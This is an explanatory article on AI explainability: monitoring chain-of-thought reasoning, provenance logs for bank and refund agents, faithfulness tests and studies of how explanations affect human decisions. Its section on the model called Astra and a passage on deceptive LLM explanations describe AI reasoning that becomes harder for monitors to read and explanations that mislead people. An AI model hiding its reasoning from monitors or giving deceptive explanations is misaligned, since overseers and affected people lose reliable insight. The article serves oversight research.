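Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text:

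perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ log p(tokenᵢ) )

N is the number of tokens, and p is the probability the model gave to each actual next token. A perplexity of 8 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between eight equally likely tokens. The purpose of pretraining is to lower perplexity, so developers are unlikely to give that up to keep reasoning readable. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) gathers further evidence that models with lower perplexity can do more without written reasoning, and wants every leading developer to publish how the two are related in its own models.

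OpenAI calls its two measures imperfect but expects models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they grow more intelligent. This is plausible, but neither measure tests whether the written reasoning is faithful. A model that could solve a problem without writing out its reasoning may still write down how it solved it, and a controllable model may write honestly unless it has a reason not to.

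The effect of reinforcement learning on models' ability to control their chains of thought seems to vary. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* presented low controllability as reassuring, and the research behind it found that controllability fell with more reinforcement learning. By November, OpenAI was reporting that reinforcement learning can raise controllability. The two results need not conflict, because the tasks, rewards and starting models can all differ. But a developer can't assume that a trend in one family of models will continue in the next.

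Measuring late is also risky. Cheng reports that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had stronger control over its reasoning than any current model in October 2026. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the benchmark did not yet exist.

Developers who only choose between finished models also have some influence over how easily a model's reasoning can be monitored. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* found that longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor. A smaller model that reasons for longer can sometimes perform as well as a larger one and leave more reasoning for people to read, though it uses more computing time. That may be worthwhile for a bank that has to investigate complaints. In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) released code and most of the datasets in OpenAI's test suite, so a team can compare candidate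 models before choosing one.

### The dispute over Astra

These questions became public in September 2026, when The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra, would use a technique called recurrent depth. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays TechCrunch's account of the news. A model with recurrent depth, also called a looped transformer, sends its activations through some of its layers more than once before it writes the next token, so it can take more steps without writing them down.

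Before Astra's release, Marcus (2026) warned in *Red Alert* that such techniques might make monitoring difficult or impossible, and cited the 2025 position paper in support. Constantin (2026) reports in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that, after the release, safety researchers said the model seemed to do less of its reasoning in visible text. Constantin also notes that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had co-written the position paper, which asked developers to evaluate and report this property.

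OpenAI's system card for Astra, quoted in the critical essay *Astra is hard to monitor*, reports that the model's reasoning contains less evidence of misbehaviour than that of earlier models. When its reasoning was 750 to 1,250 tokens long, Astra followed instructions about how to write it 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking. OpenAI's Pachocki wrote in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that "our ability to rely on CoT [chain-of-thought] monitoring is progressively diminishing".

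The disagreement was mainly about the cause. OpenAI's Tomek Korbak, the first author of the position paper, attributed the drop to a jump in intelligence and ruled out changes to the architecture and direct pressure on the reasoning. He added that the monitors OpenAI uses in practice, which see a model's actions as well as its reasoning, still work reliably. According to 华尔街见闻's *万字详解GPT-6 Astra*, a Chinese article on the dispute, Pachocki wanted to prevent confused reporting from starting a race towards models that nobody can monitor. He said the computation in current leading models, including Astra, is no more than twice as deep as in GPT-4.

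The same article includes a translation of *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* (Raschka, 2026), in which Raschka also doubts that looping is responsible. He argues that a stronger model makes fewer mistakes and backtracks less, so it needs less written reasoning. He points out that GPT-5.6 Luna uses 80% more tokens than Sol to reach similar performance, but nobody concludes that Sol is harder to interpret.

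Raschka's argument explains shorter reasoning better than the other changes, because taking fewer wrong turns would not obviously make a model better at following instructions about how to write its reasoning. *Astra is hard to monitor* accepts that greater ability accounts for much of the decline but argues that the drop is too large for ability alone to explain. AISI estimated that Astra could solve maths problems that take a person about 30 minutes without writing any reasoning. The essay puts the figure expected from Astra's general ability at between 5 and 9 minutes. AISI warned that Astra may have seen some of the test problems in training, which would inflate the estimate.

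Pachocki's comparison with GPT-4 limits how much the architecture could have contributed, because a model whose depth has at most doubled can't take many more unwritten steps per token. But better training could also let it accomplish more in each step. OpenAI's November study gives the critics some support, since it found that certain architectural changes help models reason without text, but it doesn't establish how much recurrent depth affected Astra. The clearest evidence would come from training two otherwise identical models, one with recurrent depth and one without, and comparing their reasoning.

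The cause of the drop determines what developers can do about it. If greater intelligence alone makes reasoning less informative, every leading developer will face the same problem, and avoiding recurrent depth won't solve it. If architecture or training data caused much of the drop, OpenAI could reverse some of it. The system card describes work on both possibilities, including attempts to undo the rise in controllability, training that encourages monitorability, and monitors that read activations instead of text.

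Astra does not seem to be an isolated case. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) describe AISI's pre-release testing of leading models. AISI found that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than it expected.

A bank that relies on its assistant's reasoning should therefore repeat its hint and deletion tests whenever the supplier changes the model, even if the answers look the same. It should also keep that reasoning out of refusal letters and give applicants tested counterfactual explanations instead.

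## Recording a system's steps so that they can be explained later

Suppose a bank's model refuses an applicant a loan because a credit reference agency sent the bank another person's missed payments. The bank could give her a correct counterfactual explanation, that she would have got the loan with no missed payments, but she never missed any. Examining the model would not reveal the mistake. To find it, the bank needs a provenance record, a stored account of the data, steps, tools and people behind the output.

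The bank can't recreate this record later if nobody planned for it. By the time she complains, the agency may have corrected its file and the bank may have changed its lending rules.

### The Explainability-by-Design method

*A Methodology and Software Architecture to Support Explainability-by-Design* describes how to plan these records in three phases. In the first, requirement analysis, an expert such as a lawyer lists every explanation the system must be able to give. Each entry includes the explanation's minimum content and a sample of the finished text. For a credit card application, one entry came from European data protection law and required the explanation to include the main data behind an automated decision.

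A data engineer carries out the second phase, technical design, which has four tasks. The first is to design the provenance record. The engineer works out where the system holds each fact in the sample text, how that fact contributes to the decision and who is responsible for each step. Huynh and colleagues used PROV, a standard from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C). PROV has three basic types: entities such as a credit report, activities such as calculating a score, and agents, which here are the people, organisations or software responsible.

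The engineer describes the record in templates with blanks. For example, one template states that an entry in the electoral register came from a data provider, with blanks for the entry and the provider. When the bank's system makes a decision, it only has to log the values for the blanks. A separate service stores these values and fills in the templates when somebody asks for an explanation.

Next, the engineer writes queries that start from a decision and follow the links back to the facts an explanation needs. The engineer then writes text plans, which are sentence templates with blanks for the query results. A finished sentence might read "Your credit score was affected by your salary (record 960) and a late payment (record 956)." The same plan can produce a version for the bank's support staff that refers to "the borrower's" score. Finally, the engineer loads everything into the service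 and tests it on sample decisions. Huynh and colleagues chose not to have a language model write the text, because explanations required by law must be precise and language models can write false statements.

Fixed wording can still overstate what the query shows. The query finds records that the system used to reach the decision, but it doesn't establish that the salary changed the score, or in which direction. "We used these records to calculate your score" would be safer. To explain the salary's effect on the score, the bank would need another method, such as SHAP. Huynh and colleagues suggest adding the results of such methods to the provenance record.

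In the third phase, validation, the people responsible for the system check whether the explanations suit their audience and serve their purpose.

### Two test applications

Huynh and colleagues tried the technical phase on credit card decisions, with help from a credit reference agency, and on the allocation of school places, with help from a local education authority. In the schools case, the aim was to explain to parents why their child had not got their first choice of school. The partners could not share personal data, so the researchers simulated both kinds of decision.

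| | Credit cards | School places |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation requirements | 7 | 4 |
| Sentences to produce | 34 | 12 |
| Provenance templates | 11 | 7 |
| Text plans | 22 | 11 |
| Estimated effort | 29.6 person-days | 3.2 person-days |
| Effort per sentence | 6.5 hours | 2 hours |

The researchers estimated the effort from the dates of the first and last changes to their files and the share of working time each engineer spent on the project. The credit card figure includes some of the work to build the service, so they consider the school figure more typical. They call even two hours per sentence an upper bound, because they had no visual tools.

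These estimates seem optimistic, because the engineers were three of the paper's authors and had already completed one application when they began the second. The estimates also leave out requirement analysis, validation and connecting the service to a live system. A bank using the method for the first time will probably need longer.

There is little evidence that the explanations helped anyone. Eight people from the credit agency and four from a school admissions team were overwhelmingly positive about them, but the researchers don't report asking any card applicants or parents.

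The engineers had to revise earlier work 13 times, sometimes because a sentence in an explanation needed data that the provenance templates had not captured. The decisions were simulated, so the engineers could easily fix this by changing the template and running the simulation again. A bank that discovered the same gap after launch would have lost that data for every earlier decision. This is a good reason to write the sample explanations before deciding what to log.

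### How developers trace an agent's run

When a language model acts as an agent, it chooses its steps as it goes, so an engineer can't list them all in advance. Developers instead record each step as a timed entry called a span. Each span includes its own identifier and that of the span above it, so software can arrange the spans as a tree. The whole run is at the top, with model calls, document searches and tool calls beneath it. If the agent hands work to another agent, that agent's steps form a branch or a linked tree.

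OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, provides a common format for such records. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* gives standard names to operations, such as "chat" for a model call and "execute_tool" for a tool call. It also has fields for the agent's version, the data source, the model that the developer requested and the model that produced the response. The two models can differ because a supplier may use a particular dated version to answer a request for "gpt-4". A log that contains only the requested name may not identify the model behind a decision.

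Approvals need their own log entries. According to Anthropic's documentation, its Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents, records the wait for permission separately from the tool's work. For agents that Anthropic hosts, an event records whether a person allowed or denied a particular tool call. If one application serves many customers, the Agent SDK's entries identify only the application's account by default, so developers have to add the identity of the customer for whom the agent acted.

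The shared format is usable but unfinished. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reports that the project moved the conventions to their own repository in June 2026. The conventions were still marked as in development on 21 August and had no official release. Suppliers are adopting the format anyway. Smith (2026), in *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack*, describes an export feature that Anthropic launched as a public beta in October, and Salesforce's *Export Agentforce Session Tracing Data (Beta)* describes a similar one.

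Adding the conventions to a new agent framework still takes substantial engineering time, according to OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026). The project has been testing whether AI agents can do much of this work while engineers review the results. Because field names may still change, developers should store the version of the conventions with each trace.

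A tree of timed entries shows the order of events but not necessarily which earlier result a later step used. *PROV-AGENT* (2025) addresses this by extending the W3C standard to prompts, model calls and tool calls, with explicit links between them. *AgentTrails* (2026) tries to reconstruct the links afterwards from ordinary logs. This work is preliminary, and no benchmark with known answers exists to measure how often the reconstructed links are right. Recording the links during the run is probably safer.

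### A refund refused by mistake

Suppose an online shop uses an agent to handle refunds. On 20 November, a customer asks to return a coat that arrived on 28 October. The shop accepts returns within 30 days of delivery, so she still has a week left, but the agent refuses. The log of its run might look like this:

| Time | Entry | Recorded content |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 s | Run starts | Agent version, order number and the customer's message |
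| 0.2 s | Model call | Model version, and a request to look up the order |
| 1.4 s | Tool call: find order | Ordered 14 October, delivered 28 October |
| 1.7 s | Document search | Refund policy, version 7: 30 days from delivery |
| 2.1 s | Model call | A request to check the dates, with 14 October as the start date |
| 3.2 s | Tool call: check dates | 37 days have passed, so the request is too late |
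| 3.4 s | Model call | The refusal sent to the customer |
| 4.6 s | Run ends | Completed without errors, with no approval requested |

An investigator can quickly rule out several causes. The order record was correct, the agent found the current policy, and the tool counted the days correctly from the date it received. The mistake came at 2.1 seconds, when the model supplied the order date instead of the delivery date. The Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) lists "right tool, wrong input" as a common failure in its 2026 guide to monitoring agents. The log also shows that nobody approved the refusal. A shop might require approval only for paying refunds, and this case is a reason to reconsider that.

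The shop can now give the customer a true explanation without examining the model's activations. The agent counted 37 days from the day she ordered the coat, but it should have counted 23 days from the day the coat arrived. A text plan could produce this explanation directly from the log.

*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the evidence that supports an outcome from the steps that influenced it. The result of the date check influenced the refusal, but the policy and the delivery date supported a refund. A log that listed all three as "sources" would make the refusal look better supported than it was.

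The log doesn't show why the model chose 14 October. The tool's input may have had a vague name such as "start_date", or the model may have learned from other shops' policies that the period usually begins with the purchase. If the log includes the model's reasoning text, that text may suggest an answer, though it might not accurately describe how the model chose the date.

*Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes a partial check on an agent's account of its own work. The agent records its plans and steps, while separate software captures its tool calls, commands and file changes. Another program then compares the two records. This could expose an agent that reported checking a policy it never opened, but it can't verify the agent's stated reasons because there is no independent record of them.

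The shop could try Karvonen and colleagues' renaming test by renaming the input to "delivery_date" and rerunning the case many times. If the mistake became much rarer, the old name was almost certainly contributing to it. This wouldn't prove what happened in the customer's own run, but it would justify the change.

A different design might avoid the question. If the date tool took the order number and looked up the delivery date itself, the model would no longer choose a date, and a developer could read the rule in the code.

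### The cost of a useful log

The shop could find the mistake only because its log included the content of each step. The coding assistant that OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call* uses to demonstrate the format does not record prompts or tool arguments by default, because they may contain sensitive data. With similar settings, the shop's log would have listed successful steps with their durations and token counts, but no dates.

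Recording content takes more storage than people might expect, because each model call usually receives the conversation so far and a simple log stores the same text repeatedly. If an agent makes 20 calls and each adds 2,000 tokens to the conversation, the final conversation has 40,000 tokens but the logged inputs total 420,000. Storing each message once and referring to it by number avoids most of this repetition.

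AAIF recommends a "context receipt", which lists the documents and versions the model received without copying their text. This saves space, but the shop must then keep every old version of its policy. AAIF also advises recording full content only for failures, debugging and a sample of other runs. That is sensible for most monitoring, but the refund run completed without errors, so its full content would probably not have been recorded. A company whose agent makes decisions about people should record enough content to explain every refusal.

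Logs that record content can expose private information. Anthropic's audit export for its Microsoft Office add-ins, for example, includes prompts, tool inputs and outputs, and document addresses. AAIF recommends removing sensitive data before it leaves the company's trusted systems, and its sample entry hides all of a tool's arguments. Hiding every argument would have hidden the wrong date in the refund case. The shop should decide field by field what to hide, perhaps keeping dates and order numbers but removing names and addresses. It should also restrict who can read the log, and delete entries once it no longer needs them, unless the law requires it to keep them.

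A log can also be incomplete without anyone noticing. By default, if Anthropic's Agent SDK cannot deliver its traces, it discards them without reporting an error, and the agent keeps running. This is reasonable for monitoring speed, but not for recording decisions about people. The shop could hold back each refusal until its database confirms that the record is stored. It should also protect the record against later changes. Few of the systems surveyed by Wang, Zhang and colleagues are reported to do this.

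The OpenTelemetry conventions do not expose a model's private reasoning, so if the supplier returns only the final output, the log will contain what the model received and what it chose, but not the reasoning in between. The shop could ask the model to write a short reason for each tool call, but that reason might not reflect how the model made the choice.

The shop also can't count on recovering a missing detail by repeating the run. OpenTelemetry's conventions include a field for a seed, a number that controls random choices, but describe it as only making the same result "more likely". Some agent software can replay a run from its stored entries without calling the model again. A replay of the refund case would show the wrong date every time, whereas a new run might approve the refund, and the investigator would not see the mistake.

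## Testing whether an explanation is true and useful

The online shop could check its explanation of the refused refund against a log. No log records how a bank's model weighed an applicant's debt against her income, so the bank has to test its explanation indirectly. It needs to check whether the explanation is faithful to the model and whether it is useful, meaning that it helps its reader do something better. An explanation often has one of these qualities without the other. For example, a loan officer could receive an accurate list of 40 attributions and still approve the same bad loans as before. Satisfaction surveys measure neither quality, because people can like an explanation that is false and doesn't help them.

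### Deleting and inserting inputs

A deletion test starts with a real case and replaces its inputs one at a time, beginning with the one the explanation ranks as most important. If the ranking is faithful, the model's score should fall quickly. An insertion test starts with replacement values everywhere and restores the real ones in the same order, so the score should rise quickly. The usual summary is the area under the curve:

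area = (1/n) × Σ (pₖ₋₁ + pₖ) / 2

Here n is the number of inputs, pₖ is the model's score after k changes, and the sum runs from k = 1 to n. Suppose a model with four inputs gives an applicant a refusal score of 0.80. Replacing her inputs with typical values, in the order of the explanation, lowers the score to 0.45, 0.30, 0.25 and finally 0.20, for an area of 0.375. Restoring them raises it from 0.20 to 0.50, 0.65, 0.75 and 0.80, for an area of 0.60. If random orders average 0.49 on both tests, the explanation is better than chance. Some researchers combine the two results by subtracting the deletion area from the insertion area, as in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026).

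The comparison with random rankings matters because well-known methods can score worse than them. In *Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier* (2025), SHAP had a worse average insertion score than a random ranking. The paper presents a rival method, and its tests filled the masked inputs with random numbers, so the result may reflect the set-up as much as SHAP.

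For text, *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) removes 5% of the tokens at each of 20 steps and records how often the predicted label changes. A high deletion score is good in this version, but a low score is good in the loan example, so developers who compare published scores need to check which version each paper used.

The main weakness of both tests is that their results depend on the replacement value. Replacing a card debt of £9,000 with zero makes an applicant look unusually safe, while replacing it with the average may barely change her score. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, ran the deletion test on more than 15 attribution methods for an image classifier, using over 2,000 images. The ranking of the methods depended heavily on what replaced the pixels, such as zeros, noise or averages.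 They also proved that the best method changes with the replacement even for a simple linear model. A team could therefore get its preferred method ranked first by choosing a replacement that favours it.

Insertion rankings were much steadier, but Picard and colleagues don't find this reassuring, because 80% of the insertion score came from images very unlike the model's normal inputs. The metric therefore seems to favour whichever method makes the image resemble normal inputs fastest. None of the standard replacements they tried both removed the information and kept the image natural.

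Even a good score covers only the relationship between inputs and output. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) points out that both tests follow a single sequence of altered inputs. The model may process these inputs through different internal steps than it used for the original.

### Scrambling the model

An explanation of a model should change if the model does. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) used this idea in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* to test methods that highlight the pixels behind an image classifier's output. They replaced the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output backwards, and compared the highlighted images before and after. They also trained models on shuffled labels, which a model can fit only by memorising its examples.

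Simple gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to each pixel, changed as they should when the model's weights were randomized. Guided backpropagation, a popular method that produces sharper pictures, hardly changed even when every weight was random. Its pictures closely resembled those from an edge detector, which outlines shapes without using any model. People had presumably found the pictures convincing because they outlined the right object.

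The result can depend on how researchers measure change. With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after researchers scrambled several blocks of layers, and the map still resembled the original when they ignored plus and minus signs. When they included the signs, the correlation fell to zero almost immediately.

The result can also depend on the test images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation also passed on these images. A photograph with a single object is a poor test, since a method that always outlines the object will often look right. Passing proves little in any case, because an explanation that changed at random would also pass.

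The check is still worth running on a lending model. SHAP and LIME query the model directly, so they should pass easily, and a failure would probably mean that the software is explaining an old version of the model. Failure is more likely if a language model writes the explanation from the applicant's file and the word "refused", because it could produce the same sensible paragraph about her debts whichever model made the decision.

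### Planting a flaw

Another way to get a known answer is to build a model with a deliberate fault and see whether the explanations reveal it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues did this in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022). They pasted a hospital's tag onto the hand X-rays of all the youngest children in a dataset, then trained a model to estimate bone age. Other models learned to rely on a striped pattern or a blurred background. To confirm that a model had learned the fault, the researchers added the tag, stripes or blur to images without it. They counted the model as flawed if this switched its answer to the associated class more than 85% of the time, and as normal if it did so less than 10% of the time.

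When the researchers knew what to look for, attribution methods could find the tag and the stripes but were less effective with the blur. They also wrongly highlighted a tag that a normal model did not use. Then 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, judged whether models that classify dog breeds were ready for use. No explanation method helped people who had not been warned about possible faults. Among those who had been warned, only one method helped, and only with visible faults. That method measures how strongly the output depends on a concept the user supplies, so the user must already suspect the right concept.

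*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes part of this and argues, using a different measure, that some methods may detect unknown faults. But developers may not notice a difference that software can measure.

The choice of planted flaw has a large effect on the result. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026) describes an auditor that could only query models that predicted patients' outcomes, without knowing what flaws the researchers had planted. In all three runs, it found a reversed effect of unconsciousness, which changed predictions enormously for 1% of patients. It never found a reversed effect of a visuospatial disorder, which changed predictions for 18% of patients by much less. A team that plants only dramatic flaws will overestimate how well its explanations reveal flaws. Planted flaws may also be easier to find than natural ones,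 as the hidden motivation in Anthropic's auditing game probably was.

### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, sort evaluations by how close they come to real use.

| Level | Who takes part | Example at a bank |
|---|---|---|
| Application-grounded | Real users doing the real task | Loan officers decide on applications with and without explanations |
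| Human-grounded | People doing a simplified task | Members of the public predict what the model will decide |
| Functionally grounded | Nobody | Software runs a deletion test |

Tests without people are inexpensive, but Doshi-Velez and Kim consider them most appropriate after experiments with people have shown that the measure tracks something useful. They recommend that tests with real users compare the system's explanations with ones written by people. For example, a bank might find that a two-sentence note from an experienced colleague helps officers more than any chart the system produces.

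In forward simulation, a common human-grounded task, people receive an input and an explanation and predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. In counterfactual simulation, they also see the output and say what would change it. The bank's requirement that 24 of 30 people can say what would have changed a refusal is a counterfactual simulation test. The explanation in a forward simulation mustn't give away the answer, so it is safer to explain one set of decisions and ask for predictions about another.

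This task tests truth and clarity together, because a false explanation should lead to wrong predictions. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 720 small language models, each trained to follow a hidden decision rule. Some models also learned to state their true rule, and others to state a false one. Another language model received 10 decisions and predicted 90 more. True explanations raised its accuracy from 73.0% to 81.8%. With false explanations, its accuracy was 73.1%, compared with 75.0% from the decisions alone, a difference within the margin of error. Where the models' own explanations were missing or false, gradient-based attribution added 3 to 5 percentage points, while sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing did not reliably help.

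Someone who can predict a model's outputs well may not make better decisions with it. A loan officer might learn that the model always rejects applicants with two missed payments and still not know when that is a mistake.

### What explanations do to people's decisions

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) describes a problem with earlier studies that had found explanations helpful. In one study, people detected fake hotel reviews with 51.1% accuracy on their own and 74.6% with an AI that explained its answers. But the AI alone was 87.0% accurate, so people could improve just by agreeing with it more often.

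They therefore chose tasks that people and the AI did about equally well. Participants judged whether reviews of beer or books were positive, or answered logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Some saw only the AI's recommendation and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, such as highlighted words or, for the LSAT, a short argument written by an expert. Each condition had about 100 people.

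On the beer reviews, people working alone scored 82%, and the AI scored 84%. People who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence scored 89%, while those who were given an explanation of the recommendation scored 88%. No type of explanation did significantly better than showing the confidence on any of the three tasks. On the beer reviews and the LSAT, explaining the AI's preferred answer helped people when the AI was right but hurt them when it was wrong. The participants were online workers, not professionals, but the study was an unusually fair test of explanations because both the people and the AI had something to contribute.

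Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. They measured effects with Hedges' g, roughly the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone (g = −0.23). Whether the AI gave an explanation made no significant difference to either comparison.

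In *AutoAnalysis*, their update covering newer experiments with generative AI, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to collect 1,955 results from 420 papers. The overall pattern was similar: people working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35). This time, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone. The researchers treat this finding as exploratory because they checked many features without correcting for the number of comparisons, and the experiments with explanations may differ in other ways.

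This result could also occur without any improvement in judgement. If the AI is usually better than the person, anything that makes the person follow it more will raise their score. To find out whether explanations improve judgement, researchers need to look separately at cases where the AI is wrong.

Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, tested explanations from GPT-4o. Each of 320 participants made 20 predictions, either about whether someone earned above a certain income or about whether a student would pass a course. They saw the AI's prediction alone or with an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the four conditions. People followed the AI significantly more often with a neutral explanation than with none, and much of the increase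 came from cases where the AI was wrong.

The extremely persuasive versions slowed people down but did not increase reliance further, perhaps because people found them suspicious. GPT-4o is an old model, but the researchers compared its explanations with those of newer models and didn't expect a very different result.

Dishonest explanations can persuade people. Marusich and colleagues cite an experiment by Danry and colleagues (2025) in which deceptive explanations from language models changed people's beliefs about misinformation more often than honest ones did. They also cite Steyvers and colleagues (2025), who found that people given explanations tend to overestimate how accurate a language model is.

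There are also positive results. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered 72.5% of LSAT questions correctly when they saw a language model's explanations, compared with 48.5% when they saw only its predictions. The model alone scored 60%. People who saw explanations were also better at rejecting the model's wrong answers, so they were not just agreeing with it more. The groups seem to have had only about 20 people each. The explanations may have helped partly because a reader can check an argument about a logic puzzle against the puzzle itself, which isn't possible with a claim that a stranger's education implies a high income. But when Bansal and colleagues showed people expert arguments on LSAT questions, the arguments gave no benefit beyond that of the confidence score, so explanations that readers can check may still not be enough.

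Examples may work better than highlighted inputs. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes two experiments by Chen and colleagues, one with tabular data and one with text, in which only explanations that showed similar past cases improved people's performance. For example, a loan officer could compare an application with two similar past ones and see how those loans turned out.

Developers can also train models to write explanations that help people decide. In *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026), people had to tell human writing from AI writing. They scored 50.2% without help and between 51.2% and 55.2% with five other kinds of explanation. With explanations from a model trained on records of real people's decisions, they scored 63.8%. Training on a language model's decisions instead led to a score of only 55.2%.

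Replacing human participants with a language model can mislead a team about whether its explanations work. Given the untrained explanations, the language model was right 76.4% of the time, while people were close to guessing. A team that tested only the language model would have wrongly concluded that its explanations worked for people.

### A test plan for a small team

The plan below is for a bank whose officers see a model's recommendation with a list of attributions. The numbers are examples, and the team should set its own before seeing any results.

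| Test | What the team does | Pass criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Scrambled model | Explains 100 held-back cases with the real model and with a copy trained on shuffled outcomes | The average rank correlation between the two sets, keeping plus and minus signs, is below 0.3 |
| Deletion and insertion | Tests 200 held-back cases with two replacement values, and compares each with 20 random orders | The explanations beat the random orders on both tests with both values, by more than chance would explain |
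| Planted flaws | Gives reviewers the explanations from five flawed and five normal copies of the model | The reviewers name at least four of the flaws and raise no more than one false alarm |
| Decision trial | Has 30 officers judge 60 past loans each, half with explanations and half with only the recommendation and its confidence | Accuracy rises by more than chance would explain, and the 95% confidence interval rules out a rise of 10 points or more in acceptance of wrong recommendations |

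A colleague outside the team should plant the flaws and keep the answers secret. They might reverse the effect of income in one copy and add an odd jump at a certain age in another. At least one flaw should affect only a few applicants. Reviewers who guessed whether each copy was flawed would meet both limits less than 4% of the time, even if they didn't have to name the flaws.

The decision trial should use loans the bank granted, because only those have a known outcome. The recommendation should be wrong for 20 of the 60 loans, split evenly between the two conditions, and each loan should appear with an explanation for half the officers. A trial of this size would measure the change in accuracy to within about 4 percentage points and the change in acceptance of wrong recommendations to within about 8, so it could detect a serious problem but not a small one. With more officers, the bank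 could add a group that sees an empty explanation, such as "We considered several financial factors." If that raises reliance as much as the real explanation does, the officers are responding to the presence of a reason rather than its content.

If the system explains a language model's answers, the team can edit whatever the explanation names as the cause and rerun the prompt 30 times, instead of using the deletion test. Karvonen and colleagues counted an edit as changing a behaviour if the behaviour's frequency moved by at least 50 percentage points, and as having no effect if it moved by 15 or less.

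The team should run the decision trial last, because there is no point in asking 30 officers to use a false explanation. Judging by the published experiments, many faithful explanations will fail the trial. If one does, the bank should probably show officers only the recommendation and its confidence, or try similar past cases instead. It can keep the attributions for developers looking for faults. It can also test the explanations for applicants separately, since an applicant needs to understand a refusal rather than judge whether the model is right.

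## How explainability is taught, and what the courses achieve

Explainability courses are of two main kinds. Courses on explanation methods teach students to explain a model's output in terms of its inputs and report the results to an audience. Courses on mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model's internal parts produce its output, focus on language models. Students tend to rate both kinds highly, but there is no good evidence yet that either leads them to build systems people can understand.

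### Edinburgh's course on explanation methods

The University of Edinburgh taught explanation methods to master's students. According to *Explainability in machine learning* (2025), a main aim was to prevent the kind of misuse that Kaur, Nori and colleagues had found among professional data scientists. Two of the nine lectures introduced machine learning and explainability, six covered particular methods, and the last covered future research. Students learned about SHAP, counterfactuals and anchors. They also learned to plot how a model's output changes with one input, measure how much a single training example affected the model, and extract short rules from a large collection of decision trees. In four tutorials, they tried methods in notebooks, which combine code, results and text.

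Each lecture ends with three open questions, such as how a biased model could be designed to produce misleading SHAP explanations. The teachers present every method as an example of a broader type of explanation, so that students can understand the methods that replace it. They recommend spending 30% of a course on concepts, 50% on particular methods and 20% on practical work that combines them. An earlier account, *Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022), includes a lecture about Jane, an imaginary data scientist with a loan model. Her colleagues keep asking questions that her current method can't answer. For example, SHAP doesn't show at what salary the model would approve an applicant, so she plots the model's output against salary.

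For the final project, students choose their own data and model, apply at least two post-hoc methods, and use the results to persuade an imaginary stakeholder to accept or reject the model. This takes at least 14 hours. The project is valuable because it makes students connect an explanation to a decision. But no real stakeholder reads the result, and a student who argues against a model has a reason to show only the explanations that make it look bad. Giving marks for evidence against the student's own recommendation would reduce that incentive.

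Sixteen students answered a questionnaire after the last lecture, before they knew their final results. On average, they rated the benefit to their understanding at 4.56 out of 5, but their confidence in applying the methods to their own models at 3.5. The article also reports a total score of 12,050 on a standard set of 12 questions about teaching quality, each scored from −100 to 100. If everyone answered every question, the average was about 63, where 50 means "agree" and 100 means "strongly agree".

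The abstract adds that 89% of students demonstrated "confidence in multi-perspective model analysis", which means that they used three or more explanation methods in the final project, when two would have been enough. The article doesn't state how many students that was. It can't be a share of the 16 who answered the questionnaire, because no whole number out of 16 rounds to 89%. The 2022 account examined 19 first assignments, and 17 of 19 rounds to 89%, but so does 24 of 27. The figure counts methods, and students may have added a third because they felt confident or because they hoped for a better mark.

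The students' work is better evidence than their ratings. Without being told to, about 26% tried a readable model as well as an unreadable one. Most of those who used three or more methods compared SHAP's importance scores with LIME's. Both are good habits, but 15% of students only just passed, because they made too little use of their explanations when arguing for or against the model. On the first assignment, students could run the code but had trouble interpreting SHAP's charts, as the professionals had. The teachers did not repeat Kaur and colleagues' test, so nobody knows whether the course prevents the misuse that prompted it.

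*Explainability in machine learning* suggests giving students deliberately flawed explanations and asking what is wrong with them, which would be good practice for that test. It also offers "credit history accounts for 40% of loan decisions" as a model for putting SHAP results into plain language. That wording could do harm, because a stakeholder would probably think credit history decided 40% of the loans, which is not what a 40% share of the SHAP attribution means.

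### Courses on the inside of language models

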